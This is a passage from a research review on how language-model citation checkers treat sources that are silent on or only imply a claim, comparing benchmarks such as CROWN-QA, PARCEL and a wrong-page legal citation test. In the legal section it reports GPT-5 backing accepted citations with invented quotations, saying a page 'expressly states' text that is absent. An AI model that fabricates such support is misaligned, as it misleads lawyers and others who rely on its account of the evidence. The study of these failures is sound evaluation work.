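The passages in Implied NLI are conversations and social scenes, and Havaldar and colleagues warn that training on them may not carry over to medical or legal text. Even within the dataset, a model trained only on the conversations scored 69.5% on the social scenes, compared with 91.3% for a model trained on social scenes. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) shows how different legal implication can be. It tests whether an inference model can tell that a passage from a French court decision applies a particular legal rule. Without training on court decisions, the model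 did barely better than chance. Training on them helped, but a simple method based on word frequencies still did better.

### How far people agree

Even trained annotators disagree about where the boundary lies. Jeretič and colleagues had three specialists in semantics and pragmatics look for implicatures and presuppositions in 200 pairs from MultiNLI. At least one specialist found an example in 42% of the pairs, but two or more agreed on only 11 pairs.

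The specialists had to name the type of inference, which is harder than judging support. To judge support alone, Rashkin and colleagues employed nine full-time annotators, gave them feedback on their mistakes, and collected five judgements on each item. Pairs of annotators agreed 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. Two of the researchers also judged 50 examples from each of two tasks and then discussed their answers. The annotators agreed with these researchers less often than with each other, 86% of the time for news summaries and 78% for answers to questions. Most of the disagreements concerned vague or ambiguous text, and the researchers tended to be stricter than the annotators.

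People disagreed even over small gaps between an answer and its source. One answer says that John Mayer created a charitable fund, but the matching sentence in the cited document has only the surname "mayer". The annotators accepted the answer, but the researchers did not. In a similar case, an answer names Ann Veneman where the document has only "she" and "veneman", and three of the five annotators rejected it. Someone who already knows who these people are will hardly notice the missing first names.

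Havaldar and colleagues checked their own labels on 200 pairs, after working through and discussing 16 practice examples. Their agreement was 0.71 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A majority matched the dataset's label 93.5% of the time. This is good agreement for this kind of task, but other readers would probably agree less, because these six people designed the labels.

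### When people infer more than models

De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, found that people mostly accept the inferences that models draw from a text, which suggests that models don't always read too much into what they are given. They gave 30 short texts to two models, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini. Each model listed what a text expressed and what a reader could infer from it, as simple statements such as "bracelet, belongs to, Jill". It then reviewed its own inferences and discarded those it considered unsupported. Not counting people who failed attention checks, 205 students and 75 paid online workers labelled the statements as factual, deducible or wrong, and added any that were missing.

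Half of the texts described social situations. For these texts, Mistral labelled 22.5% of the statements as wrong, while the majority of participants did so for only 7%. Participants accepted 93% of the inferences that Mistral had kept and 81% of the statements it had rejected. GPT-4o mini was also significantly stricter than the participants.

The other half of the texts were shorter and more factual, and the gap nearly disappeared. Participants rejected 10.9% of Mistral's statements and Mistral rejected 14.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants rejected 1.5% of GPT-4o mini's statements on the social texts and 14.9% on the factual ones. De Santis and colleagues suggest that a short factual text gives readers less reason to accept a speculative inference. However, students judged the social texts and paid workers judged the factual ones, so the difference may come from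 the two groups' judging habits.

Participants also added many statements of their own. For the social texts, the median was 13 additions to Mistral's 9 statements and 16 additions to GPT-4o mini's 6. These seem to be combined totals from the many people who reviewed each text, so it's possible that no single person inferred more than the model did. Some additions were explicit facts that the models had missed. The models were also more cautious about the order of events. On the social texts, they found no clear relation between a third of event pairs, compared with 7% for the participants.

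This is good evidence against the view that language models always over-infer, but weaker evidence about citation checkers. The study covers only 30 texts and two older models, and the examples in the prompts influenced how readily the models discarded an inference. Participants also judged whether a statement was deducible, which is a looser standard than whether a source establishes it. When they reviewed the models' decisions to discard inferences on the social texts, only 65% of them on average held the majority view.

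### How the labelling rule changes the error rate

Suppose a checker judges 100 claims. The passages strictly support 60 of them, merely imply another 20, and are silent on the last 20. The checker accepts 58 of the supported claims, 14 of the implied ones and 4 of the silent ones. These invented numbers give two quite different pictures of the same answers:

| Rule for implied claims | False support rate | False alarm rate |
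|---|---|---|
| Count them as not addressed | 18 of 40, or 45% | 2 of 60, or 3% |
| Count them as supported | 4 of 20, or 20% | 8 of 80, or 10% |

Switching from the strict labelling rule to the liberal one more than halves the same checker's false support rate and triples its false alarm rate. Two studies that report false support rates of 45% and 20% may have tested equally good checkers. If researchers prompt the checker to accept implicit support but then label the claims strictly, part of the measured error comes from the mismatch between the two rules. The verdict on the traffic-law claim in Demir and Canbaz also depends on which rule is used.

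Giving implied claims their own label, as Implied NLI does, avoids most of this problem. The study could then report that the checker accepted 14 of the 20 implied claims and 4 of the 20 claims on which the passage is silent, and readers could count implied claims as supported or not, depending on their purpose. Annotators would still have to judge which claims are implied, so a difference of a few points between two checkers may mean little. But accepting a claim on which the passage is plainly silent is an error whether or not implied claims count as supported.

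## Experiments with incomplete lists and records

A passage that is silent on a claim usually differs from one that supports it in other ways too, such as topic, length and wording. If a model accepts the claim, it is hard to tell whether the silence caused the error. Researchers can isolate the effect by keeping the question and the listed facts the same and changing only how complete the source is. Since only this change alters the correct answer, a model that gives the same answer both times has failed to account for the source's completeness.

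Byoungjae Min and colleagues built the CROWN-QA benchmark in *When Absence Is Evidence*. Its main part has 2,500 matched pairs about invented student records, grant rules, medical contraindications, legal rules and conference proceedings. The item asked about never appears in the evidence, so the model has to choose between a definite "no" and "unknown".

In one pair, the question is whether a fictional conference, MLConf 2025, published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both versions show the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. In one version, the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, so the correct answer is "no". In the other, they come from a "highlights digest", which would leave papers out, so the correct answer is "unknown".

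Half the pairs contrast a complete source with a partial one in this way. In the other half, the scope-mismatch pairs, both sources are complete, but one covers the wrong thing, as the main-track index did in the earlier example.

The texts handle coverage in four ways. Some state it outright ("this is the complete list"), and some paraphrase it, for example by calling the source an official registry. Others only imply it through the type of source, such as "master index" or "highlights digest". The rest prominently mention a complete source as a distraction, without establishing that the items shown are complete for the question.

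Min and colleagues count over-closure among the questions whose correct answer is "unknown", and under-closure among those whose correct answer is "no". They also count the pairs in which a model answers both versions correctly. A model that always answers "no" is right half the time but never gets both versions right, so this count shows whether the model responds to completeness.

Every question in CROWN-QA invites a negative answer, so the benchmark does not test whether a model would treat a source's silence as support for an affirmative claim.

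### Over-closure without instructions

Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models: Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, which anyone can download, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. With the plainest prompt, Qwen answered "no" to 37.2% of the questions whose correct answer was "unknown", Haiku to 40.8% and Gemma to 76.0%. Under-closure was less common, at 21.6% for Qwen, 11.8% for Haiku and 0.9% for Gemma. Qwen got both versions right in 43% of pairs, Haiku in 48% and Gemma in 23%.

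Even the plainest prompt included a question about whether the absence "licenses a negative answer" and listed "unknown" as an option. Someone who just asks a chatbot whether a paper exists gives no such hint, so these rates may differ in ordinary use.

The models detected that a list covered the wrong thing (a scope mismatch) much more often than they detected that it was incomplete. When one source was complete and the other partial, Qwen answered "no" to both versions in 57% of pairs, Haiku in 68% and Gemma in 98%. For scope-mismatch pairs, the figures were 15%, 13% and 54%.

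The models did worst when the source type only implied that coverage was partial. Qwen correctly answered "unknown" in 24.7% of these cases, Haiku in 13.1% and Gemma in none. They were right 86% to 100% of the time when the source type implied complete coverage, but largely because they said "no" to nearly everything. The partial sources had four names ("activity feed", "update bulletin", "highlights digest" and "briefing summary"), and the models did badly on all of them.

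Min and colleagues set the correct answers in these cases when they built the items, without using human annotators, and some of the answers are open to dispute. Saying that the master index "lists these paper titles" doesn't strictly rule out others, so a reader who knows that conferences publish more than three papers might answer "unknown" even there. This weakens the under-closure figures for these items, but it does little to excuse over-closure, since a highlights digest is a poor basis for a definite "no".

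### What instructions changed

Min and colleagues tried six other prompts. The simplest added the rule that "no" requires evidence complete for the exact scope of the question. Three more combined this rule with step-by-step reasoning, with an instruction to answer "unknown" when unsure, or with a second call in which the model reviewed its first answer. The last two replaced the rule with a "certificate", in which the model writes down what the question covers, what the evidence covers, and whether the evidence is complete for the question. A program turns that final judgement into the answer. Each cell shows the over-closure rate followed by the under-closure rate, in percent:

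| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 37 / 22 | 41 / 12 | 76 / 1 |
| Rule | 27 / 13 | 13 / 20 | 45 / 5 |
| Rule, with reasoning | 28 / 4 | 12 / 8 | 25 / 5 |
| Rule, "unknown" when unsure | 13 / 31 | 12 / 22 | 31 / 7 |
| Rule, with self-review | 9 / 42 | 17 / 13 | 52 / 2 |
| Certificate | 20 / 14 | 13 / 11 | 56 / 2 |
| Certificate, with reasoning | 25 / 4 | 18 / 7 | 40 / 2 |

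Min and colleagues conclude that prompting moves errors between over-closure and under-closure instead of consistently removing them. This fits Qwen's results with self-review, where over-closure fell to 9% while under-closure rose to 42%. But the conclusion seems too pessimistic about the rule combined with reasoning, which increased the share of pairs with both answers right, something that moving errors alone would not do. Compared with the default prompt, that share rose from 43% to 68% for Qwen, from 48% to 80% for Haiku and from 23% to 71% for Gemma.

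The improvement depended heavily on how the text conveyed coverage. The next table shows the percentage of complete–partial pairs that each model got right, first with the default prompt and then with the rule and reasoning:

| Coverage | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 45.4 → 94.9 | 38.0 → 100.0 | 3.8 → 99.4 |
| Paraphrased | 36.7 → 97.1 | 30.4 → 99.4 | 0.0 → 99.4 |
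| Implied by source type | 12.5 → 8.7 | 9.3 → 15.1 | 0.0 → 6.4 |
| Distracting mention | 17.3 → 33.3 | 26.6 → 75.6 | 4.5 → 61.5 |

Prompting with a clear rule and some reasoning nearly eliminated the error when the text stated what it covered. The same prompt made almost no difference when the model had to infer from the phrase "highlights digest" that the list was incomplete. Qwen with self-review did best on implicitly partial sources, getting 58% of them right. But it got only 54% of the implicitly complete sources right with that prompt, so it had mostly become more likely to answer "unknown" whether or not the source was complete.

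The certificates give some idea of where the models went wrong. For each wrong certificate, a program found the first field that disagreed with the benchmark's description of the item. This was most often the description of the evidence, which accounted for 50% of Qwen's errors, 45% of Haiku's and 72% of Gemma's. About a quarter of each model's errors began with a wrong description of the question. In the remaining errors (26% for Qwen, 31% for Haiku and 1% for Gemma), both descriptions were adequate but the final judgement was wrong.

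So Gemma's answer almost always followed from its own description of the source, but that description was often wrong. This agrees with the results by type of coverage, but it is weaker evidence about how the models reason, because a model's written description may not have determined its answer.

### Real proceedings and drug labels

The synthetic texts are short and artificial, so Min and colleagues also built 533 sets of questions from real documents. Half concern papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research. Each of these questions asks about two official collections of papers, and the evidence is either the full list of titles from both, the full list from only one, or a selection of titles from both. Only the full list from both justifies a "no". The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

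| Model and prompt | Both full lists ("no") | One full list ("unknown") | Selection ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, default | 35.0 | 93.6 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rule and reasoning | 88.7 | 99.6 | 66.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 62.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rule and reasoning | 100.0 | 98.1 | 27.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B, default | 97.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B, rule and reasoning | 100.0 | 93.6 | 3.4 |

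With the rule and reasoning, all three models handled the single full list well, but Haiku and Gemma again showed the main weakness by answering "no" to most questions about a selection of titles. Certificates with reasoning raised Haiku's score on selections to 47.4%, while Gemma reached only 8.3%.

Qwen was now too cautious by default, which it had not been on the synthetic texts. When it received the rule without reasoning, it answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, including those where "no" was justified. An over-closure rate measured for one model, with one prompt and one kind of document, may therefore not carry over to others.

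The other questions are about whether an exact phrase appears in a section of a drug label, such as "Impaired Renal Function" in the Warnings and Precautions section for atropine. The models were given the whole section, one complete subsection, or the label's opening highlights, which include a statement that they do not contain all the information needed to use the drug. By default, Haiku answered "no" 81% of the time when given the highlights, despite that statement. With the rule and reasoning, all three models were right at least 85% of the time on every kind of evidence. As with the synthetic texts, instructions worked best when the source included a statement of its limits.

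### A record with missing entries

In CROWN-QA, the list is the only evidence. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether a checker would let a silent record override other evidence that pointed the opposite way. They used the internet's technical standards, numbered documents known as RFCs, because the publisher's index records which ones later documents have replaced.

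RFC 6312, for instance, is a guide to introducing a newer internet addressing system in mobile networks. It appeared in July 2011, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later with the same title and abstract. In the test, a checker receives a question about which document specifies that title as of 1 October 2026, along with an answer that cites RFC 6312. The checker has to decide whether the answer is valid.

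Shah and colleagues wrote such an answer for each of 48 replacements. The checker always saw both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, without any sentence announcing the replacement. In most conditions it also saw a line from a record of amendments. The researchers had deleted half the replacements from this record, so for 24 of the outdated citations the line listed the old document as "in force".

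They paired each outdated citation with three correct answers as controls:

- One cites the new document.
- One cites the old document but asks about a date before its replacement. A checker that objects to old documents whatever the date will fail here.
- One cites an older document that a newer one updated without replacing. A checker that objects whenever a newer document on the same subject exists will fail here.

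A pilot showed why the date control matters. Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it also objected to 43 of the 48 answers that had been correct on their date.

Shah and colleagues counted a catch only if the checker gave replacement as its reason, because irrelevant complaints would otherwise have distorted the results. Given only the texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro found some fault with 22 of the 48 answers that cited the new document, but it never described that document as replaced or not yet published.

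With a correct record, the checkers caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A program that merely looked up each citation in the record would catch all 48, so this result reveals little about the checkers. The informative cases are the 24 whose replacement was missing from the record. The table shows how many of them each checker caught:

| Checker | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning of gaps |
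|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every checker caught far fewer cases under "in force" than under "texts only", and none caught any new ones when given the record. But "in force" is false for these documents, so that column measures trust in a wrong record as well as inference from silence.

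The wording "no replacement recorded" separates the two, because it is true. With this wording, Gemini still caught only 6 cases, GPT-5.5 10, Claude 11 and Gemma none. Shah and colleagues had not planned to compare these figures with the texts-only condition, but every answer that differed between the two conditions changed from a catch to a miss. This is good evidence that truthfully telling a checker that a record is silent can outweigh contrary evidence it has been given.

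Shah and colleagues accept that relying on the record is defensible. In the condition with the plain record, nothing in the prompt suggested that it had gaps, and most people would trust an official-looking register. The texts also do not strictly prove a replacement, since a reader has to infer it from a later date and a similar title and abstract. Even so, a good reviewer who saw two nearly identical documents would at least mention the discrepancy. The checkers rarely did, and they passed most of the missed cases without any comment.

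The reply format may partly explain that silence. In an additional test, Shah and colleagues let the checkers report that the record conflicted with the texts. Gemini did so in 14 of the 24 cases, so it could often identify the conflict when the format allowed it to report one. Gemma reported the conflict in three cases, GPT-5.5 in two and Claude in none.

The result does not depend on which entries were missing. When Shah and colleagues deleted a second random half of the record, catches fell from 22 to 4 for Gemini, 24 to 10 for GPT-5.5, 19 to 12 for Claude and 17 to 0 for Gemma. The two sets overlap and together contain 36 different replacements. Comparisons between the checkers are less certain, because in the pilot, which deleted a different set of entries, Claude lost only one of the 11 cases it had caught from the texts.

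### When the record comes with a warning

Two of the conditions in the table gave the models reason to trust the record less without changing its content. One presented the "in force" line as an unverified note from an automated tagger, and the other truthfully warned that the record omitted some replacements. Gemini and GPT-5.5 recovered most or all of their lost catches. Claude returned to its texts-only score in both conditions, but it had only eight catches to regain, and the change was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma regained at most five of its 13 lost catches.

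The false alarms also returned with the unverified note and the warning. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly treated 8 of the 48 updated documents as replaced. It made none of these errors with the "in force" line, because the record was correct about those documents, but it made 10 with the unverified note and 8 with the warning. Across the same four conditions, in that order, Gemini made 6, 0, 4 and 6 errors, and Claude made 9, 4, 9 and 7.

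A warning about missing replacements is no evidence that a particular document has been replaced, so a checker that weighed the record against the texts would have had no reason to make these errors again. Shah and colleagues therefore think that the warning made the checkers stop relying on the record and go back to the texts. But some of the false alarms are debatable. For example, RFC 8210 defines a new version of a protocol whose earlier version remains officially in force, and a reader could reasonably want the answer to cite the newer one.

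When the checkers read the texts, they seem to have detected mostly resemblance. Every updated document they wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as the newer one. They also did worse on real replacements with a changed title. From the texts, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of these 15, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma 2. An amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes, so even the texts-only scores might not hold up for contracts. Shah and colleagues had begun with Indian rules on rooftop solar power, but human reviewers disagreed with the answer key on 18 of 60 candidate cases. The researchers report that study only as a description, so their conclusions rest on a single collection of documents.

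### Stated rules and other models

A model might over-close because it doesn't realise that a source is incomplete, or because it realises this and answers "no" anyway. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) states in the prompt how complete the source is, so the model doesn't have to judge this itself. In one case, a rule allows a software service to go live once it has passed its tests and received approval. The service has passed its tests, but the record doesn't mention approval. One version of the prompt says that everything unlisted is unknown, another that it is false, and a third that the record is complete only for certain named kinds of fact.

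Most of the errors were then in the opposite direction. In the version with partial completeness, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 never answered "false" where the record was open. But where the prompt declared the record complete for the fact in question, they failed to answer "false" in 50%, 38% and 43% of cases, respectively. Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout made many errors in both directions. Llama 4 Maverick made almost none, although it is older than the DeepSeek models, so a model's age alone does not explain the differences.

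This under-closure has practical consequences. When Belardinelli and colleagues had the models approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for more information in 22% of the cases where the record already justified a denial.

Over-closure reappeared in one model when the facts were split between two sources, one complete for certain kinds of fact and one partial. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated something missing from the partial source as false in 29.7% of these cases, compared with 8.5% or less for the other five models. These are formulaic puzzles with explicit rules, so they are weak evidence of how the models would interpret a phrase like "highlights digest". They do show that over-closure isn't common to all models, and that a model given the rule may still apply it to the wrong source.

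A model that does its own searching must also check whether it has looked in enough places. *GroundEval* (2026) includes questions such as whether anyone wrote a report after a particular incident. A correct "no" earns full credit only if the model has searched the places where such a report would be, so a lucky guess after one empty search does not earn full credit.

In medicine, a missing finding matters only if it could change the decision. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, describes a chest-pain score in which 0 to 3 points mean low risk and 4 to 6 mean moderate risk. If a blood test worth up to 2 points is missing, a patient with 2 points from the other items could be in either category, but a patient with 0 is at low risk whatever the test shows. A model can go wrong by assuming that the missing test was normal or by refusing to answer when the result would make no difference.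 In *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), recent models made both mistakes, even though they could explain the scoring systems and did well when the information was complete.

In Vera Zúñiga's test on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, the system put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category when it treated every undocumented finding as normal. But the models seldom made this assumption themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to label each finding as present, absent or unknown and quote the note as evidence. It labeled a little over 1% of undocumented findings as absent, or about 0.02 per case.

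That is far below the same model's 41% over-closure rate in CROWN-QA. Requiring a quotation probably helped, because a note has no sentence to quote for a finding it never mentions, and a program reset a finding to unknown if its quotation was not in the note.

Claude Opus 5.5, a newer and more capable model, worked through the same cases on its own and could put questions to a simulated clinician. In 0.2% of cases, it answered before it had enough facts to determine the risk category. This rose to 2.7% when the clinician's replies were sometimes wrong or missing. The results are encouraging, but the model had a list of the findings it needed, which a checker given only a passage and a claim does not have. The list drew attention to each gap.

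## Tests with sources that are on topic but silent on the claim

Most cited sources are research papers, court rulings and news reports, and a passage from one can discuss the right subject at length without settling the claim. Researchers tested checkers on such passages years before ChatGPT. For *FEVER* (2018), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues created 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators who did not know the original sentences then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info", with an agreement of 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa.

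A checker can label a FEVER claim correctly without understanding the evidence. The best early system labelled 50.9% of claims correctly, but only 31.9% if it also had to produce the right evidence. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* that supported claims in FEVER share 69% of their words with the evidence, compared with 54% for "not enough info" claims, so a model can learn to guess the label from the overlap. To test whether models detect missing information, the researchers deleted sentences, phrases and single modifiers from the evidence while keeping it grammatical. For example, a sentence saying that uranium-235 was discovered in 1935 contradicts a claim that it was discovered in 2005, but not if "in 1935" is deleted. Annotators judged whether the remaining text was still enough to decide the claim. When it was not, three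 small BERT-era models detected the gap in 63% of cases if a date was missing, but in only 21% if an adverbial modifier was.

### What counts as a silent passage

A researcher who needs a passage that does not address a claim can use an empty placeholder, a text on another subject, or a closely related text that does not settle the claim. All three get the same label, but the last is much harder to recognise.

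Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, measured the difference with DeBERTa, a small classifier. They trained several copies of it to check scientific claims against research abstracts, and changed only the kind of unaddressed case that each copy learned from. They then tested the copies on 54 related but insufficient passages that two annotators had confirmed. The table shows the percentage of these passages that received each verdict:

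| Unaddressed cases in training | Not addressed (correct) | Supported | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated passages | 21.6 | 57.4 | 21.0 |
| Irrelevant sentences from predictable positions | 0.0 | 90.7 | 9.3 |
| Passages sharing many words with the claim | 69.1 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Other sentences from the cited paper | 67.9 | 7.4 | 24.7 |

A copy trained on empty placeholders scored perfectly on new placeholders but recognised none of the 54 related passages as lacking enough information. A high score on "not enough information" may therefore show only that a checker can tell when the evidence is missing or off topic. General language models don't necessarily have this weakness. Qwen2.5-7B handled the related passages well without special training, but failed on them after training on placeholders alone.

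Related passages are also harder to label. When the annotators reviewed 250 candidates, they rejected 10.8% as examples of silence because the passage supported or refuted the claim, or the case was ambiguous or faulty. Researchers who skip this check may count some correct verdicts as false support.

### Claims about court rulings

Lawyers often follow a citation with a short description of the case in brackets, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense". Demir and Canbaz built their benchmark, PARCEL, from claims in this form. A language model wrote 849 accurate descriptions of rulings that New York's highest court issued in 2024 and 2025. It then rewrote them as claims that the ruling contradicts or does not address. For this step, it was given the full ruling and told to keep to the ruling's topic and vocabulary. PARCEL has 3,396 claims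 in total, of which the rulings support a quarter, contradict half and do not address the remaining quarter.

The unaddressed claims are of three kinds:

- An invented citation brings in a relevant precedent that the ruling does not cite.
- A missing detail adds a plausible fact that the ruling leaves out, such as the length of a sentence or the name of the trial judge.
- An unaddressed argument falsely reports that the court declined to address some common defence, when the ruling never discusses it.

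Seven models received a full ruling and one claim at a time. Taken together, they marked 15.4% of the unaddressed claims as supported, compared with 4.3% of the contradicted ones. They also made the mirror error, calling 5.4% of the unaddressed claims contradicted. They wrongly flagged only 2.2% of the supported claims, so they were generally more inclined to accept than to object. The first two columns of figures below are false support rates, and the last three show how often each model correctly answered "not found", all in percent:

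| Model | False support: not addressed | False support: contradicted | Invented citation | Missing detail | Unaddressed argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 3.4 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 8.3 | 2.4 | 86 | 91 | 82 |
| GLM-4.7 | 9.6 | 1.2 | 73 | 83 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.7 | 9.1 | 80 | 97 | 66 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.6 | 3.0 | 81 | 77 | 90 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 13.4 | 6.7 | 80 | 90 | 88 |
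| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.8 | 4.4 | 24 | 45 | 72 |

Llama 3.3 70B accounts for much of the pooled figure. Without it, the average false support rate on unaddressed claims falls from 15.4% to 9.9%, while the rate on contradicted claims stays at 4.3%. The first rate is still more than twice the second, but the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, handled both types of claim almost equally well. Demir and Canbaz also conclude that invented citations are the hardest kind to detect, but that result depends on Llama too. On average, the other six models correctly judged 83% of the invented citations, 84% of the unaddressed arguments and 89% of the missing details.

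Some of these labels depend on whether a ruling is a complete record of what the claim is about. A ruling need not give the length of the defendant's sentence, so leaving it out is not evidence for or against a claim about that length. But a ruling does contain every case it cites, so "contradicted" is a reasonable label for a claim that the court relied on a precedent the text never mentions, though PARCEL counts that label as an error.

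The claims about arguments are less straightforward. If a ruling never mentions a defence, the court did not address it there. But saying that the court *declined* to address it suggests that somebody raised it, which the ruling does not establish. Accepting such a claim is a mistake, though a subtler one than accepting an invented trial judge.

### Is the "leaving the scene" label fair?

Demir and Canbaz examined the 27 claims that at least six of the seven models got wrong. They found that models often accepted claims that were legally accurate but not stated in the ruling. Their example is the traffic-law claim discussed earlier, which describes the offence although the ruling gives only a statute number.

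They label the claim "not found" partly because terms such as "leaving the scene" and "personal injury" do not appear in the ruling. That reason can't be enough, since a paraphrase can be fully supported without sharing any words with its source. Their better reason is that a reader must know or look up the statute, which makes the claim out-dependent, as Ding and colleagues use the term.

Even so, the models' answer is easy to defend. Demir and Canbaz define support as sufficient evidence to conclude that a claim accurately represents the decision, and the section number arguably provides it. Their minimal prompt only defined the task and the labels, so it may not have made clear how strictly to treat a statute number. The label is fair if the rules forbid looking up the statute, but the ruling does identify the offence, so it is a poor example of a checker mistaking silence for support.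 The error would be much clearer if the ruling did not identify the offence at all.

Demir and Canbaz report no human review of PARCEL's labels as a whole. This matters little for Llama, whose 48.8% is about 414 claims. But Gemini 3 Flash's 3.7% is about 31 claims, and a few dozen doubtful labels could explain all of them. Gemini 3 Flash had also extracted the real descriptions on which the benchmark's claims were patterned, which may have given it an advantage. PARCEL is good evidence that several capable models accept claims that a ruling doesn't address, but it isn't precise enough to rank the best of them or to show how close they are to perfect.

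### The right case, the wrong page

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Apurv Verma took real legal citations and changed what they pointed to. The lawyer's or judge's sentence stays the same, so no model has to invent claims. Some altered citations point to an unrelated case. Others, used only in the court opinions, point to another case cited in the same opinion. In the hardest version, the case is right but the page number is wrong, so the checker gets the text of a page that often concerns the same dispute and area of law but usually does not support the sentence.

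Fourteen configurations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases and 74% to 93% of the cases cited elsewhere in the same opinion. They caught fewer citations to the wrong page, 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs. Even the best configuration accepted about two in five of the wrong-page citations in court opinions.

Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims than opinions, which would make a mismatch easier to see, but did not test this. The results for briefs also rest on fewer examples. Before Verma removed citations that gave only background or procedural history, the briefs contained 145 citations with a page number, compared with 1,074 in the opinions.

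GPT-5 made its mistakes worse by inventing support for them. In about two thirds of the wrong-page citations it accepted, it claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that is not there. One test sentence cites a securities case involving Donald Trump's casinos for the principle that a court must read statements in context. The principle is on page 364, but the altered citation points to page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported it with a quotation that is not on that page. A lawyer who trusted the explanation would think the model had found the passage.

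Many of the sentences in the test quote the cited case word for word, so checking them is mostly a matter of looking for the quoted words on the page. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong-page citation for one of these sentences, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. In the other 8%, the words were on the page, and some of those citations may have been valid by chance.

When GPT-5.4 reasoned at length before answering, it caught 60% of the wrong pages in court opinions instead of 49%, and 82% instead of 64% in briefs. Its false alarm rate also fell slightly, from 15.6% to 13.1% in opinions and from 14.6% to 14.4% in briefs. Reasoning therefore made it better at telling good citations from bad ones, rather than just making it flag more citations.

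### What a stricter prompt costs

Verma's basic prompt has the model judge whether a page supports the sentence "explicitly or implicitly", with a warning that indirect references usually don't count. Under a second prompt, the model must also confirm that any quoted words appear on the page and that this page, not just the case as a whole, supports the specific claim. It may write that the page "expressly states" something only if it can find those words or a close paraphrase. The second prompt also includes an example of a page that is on topic but wrong.

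The next table gives results for seven of the fourteen configurations on court opinions, in percent, with the basic prompt before the arrow and the stricter one after it:

| Model | Wrong pages caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6 → 77.5 | 34.9 → 49.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.5 → 68.8 | 11.6 → 16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.5 → 66.3 | 15.6 → 22.6 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8 → 73.2 | 13.1 → 19.5 |
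| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 → 51.5 | 4.1 → 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 → 77.9 | 11.9 → 36.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 → 67.7 | 11.0 → 13.7 |

With the stricter prompt, every configuration caught more wrong pages but also raised more false alarms. GPT-5 improved by 14.1 points on sentences with quotations and by 10.5 on those without, so it was doing more than searching for the quoted words.

Verma concludes that the prompt makes the models more sceptical overall but not more selective. That is clearly right for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarm rate tripled. It seems too harsh for Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 points more of the wrong pages while its false alarm rate rose by one point. Opus could have judged the citations better or just become less willing to accept them, and two measurements per model aren't enough to tell which.

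Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on how common wrong pages are. Suppose that five of a brief's 100 citations point to the wrong page. At the rates in the table, GPT-5 would catch about 3.4 of them with the stricter prompt instead of 2.8, but it would also flag about 16 valid citations instead of 11. The extra false alarms aren't worth it for a routine check, though they may be for a filing in which one bad citation could bring sanctions.

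To check the labels, three legal analysts each labelled only 23 citations from each collection. Their answers matched the expected labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, though one analyst's matched only 77% of the time for opinions and 70% for briefs. The analysts read the whole cited document, while the checkers saw only the page, so the analysts' answers do not directly confirm that the page lacked support.

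Bad labels are still unlikely to explain the main result. Even if 12% of the wrong pages in opinions did support the sentence, and GPT-5 correctly accepted all of them, it would have accepted about 37% of the pages that really were wrong. *Is this Citation on Point?* therefore gives stronger evidence than PARCEL that checkers mistake a shared topic for support, although the models it tested are no longer the latest.

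### Scientific citations that are partly right

A sentence can also go beyond its source in only one respect. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts incorrect scientific citations into nine kinds. Two concern silence: "no evidence", where the cited paper contains nothing to support the claim, and "partial evidence", where it supports part of the claim but does not settle the rest. The paper's dataset, VeriCite, has 1,453 citations, each paired with a passage from the cited paper. Researchers made most of the incorrect ones by deliberately distorting correct citations.

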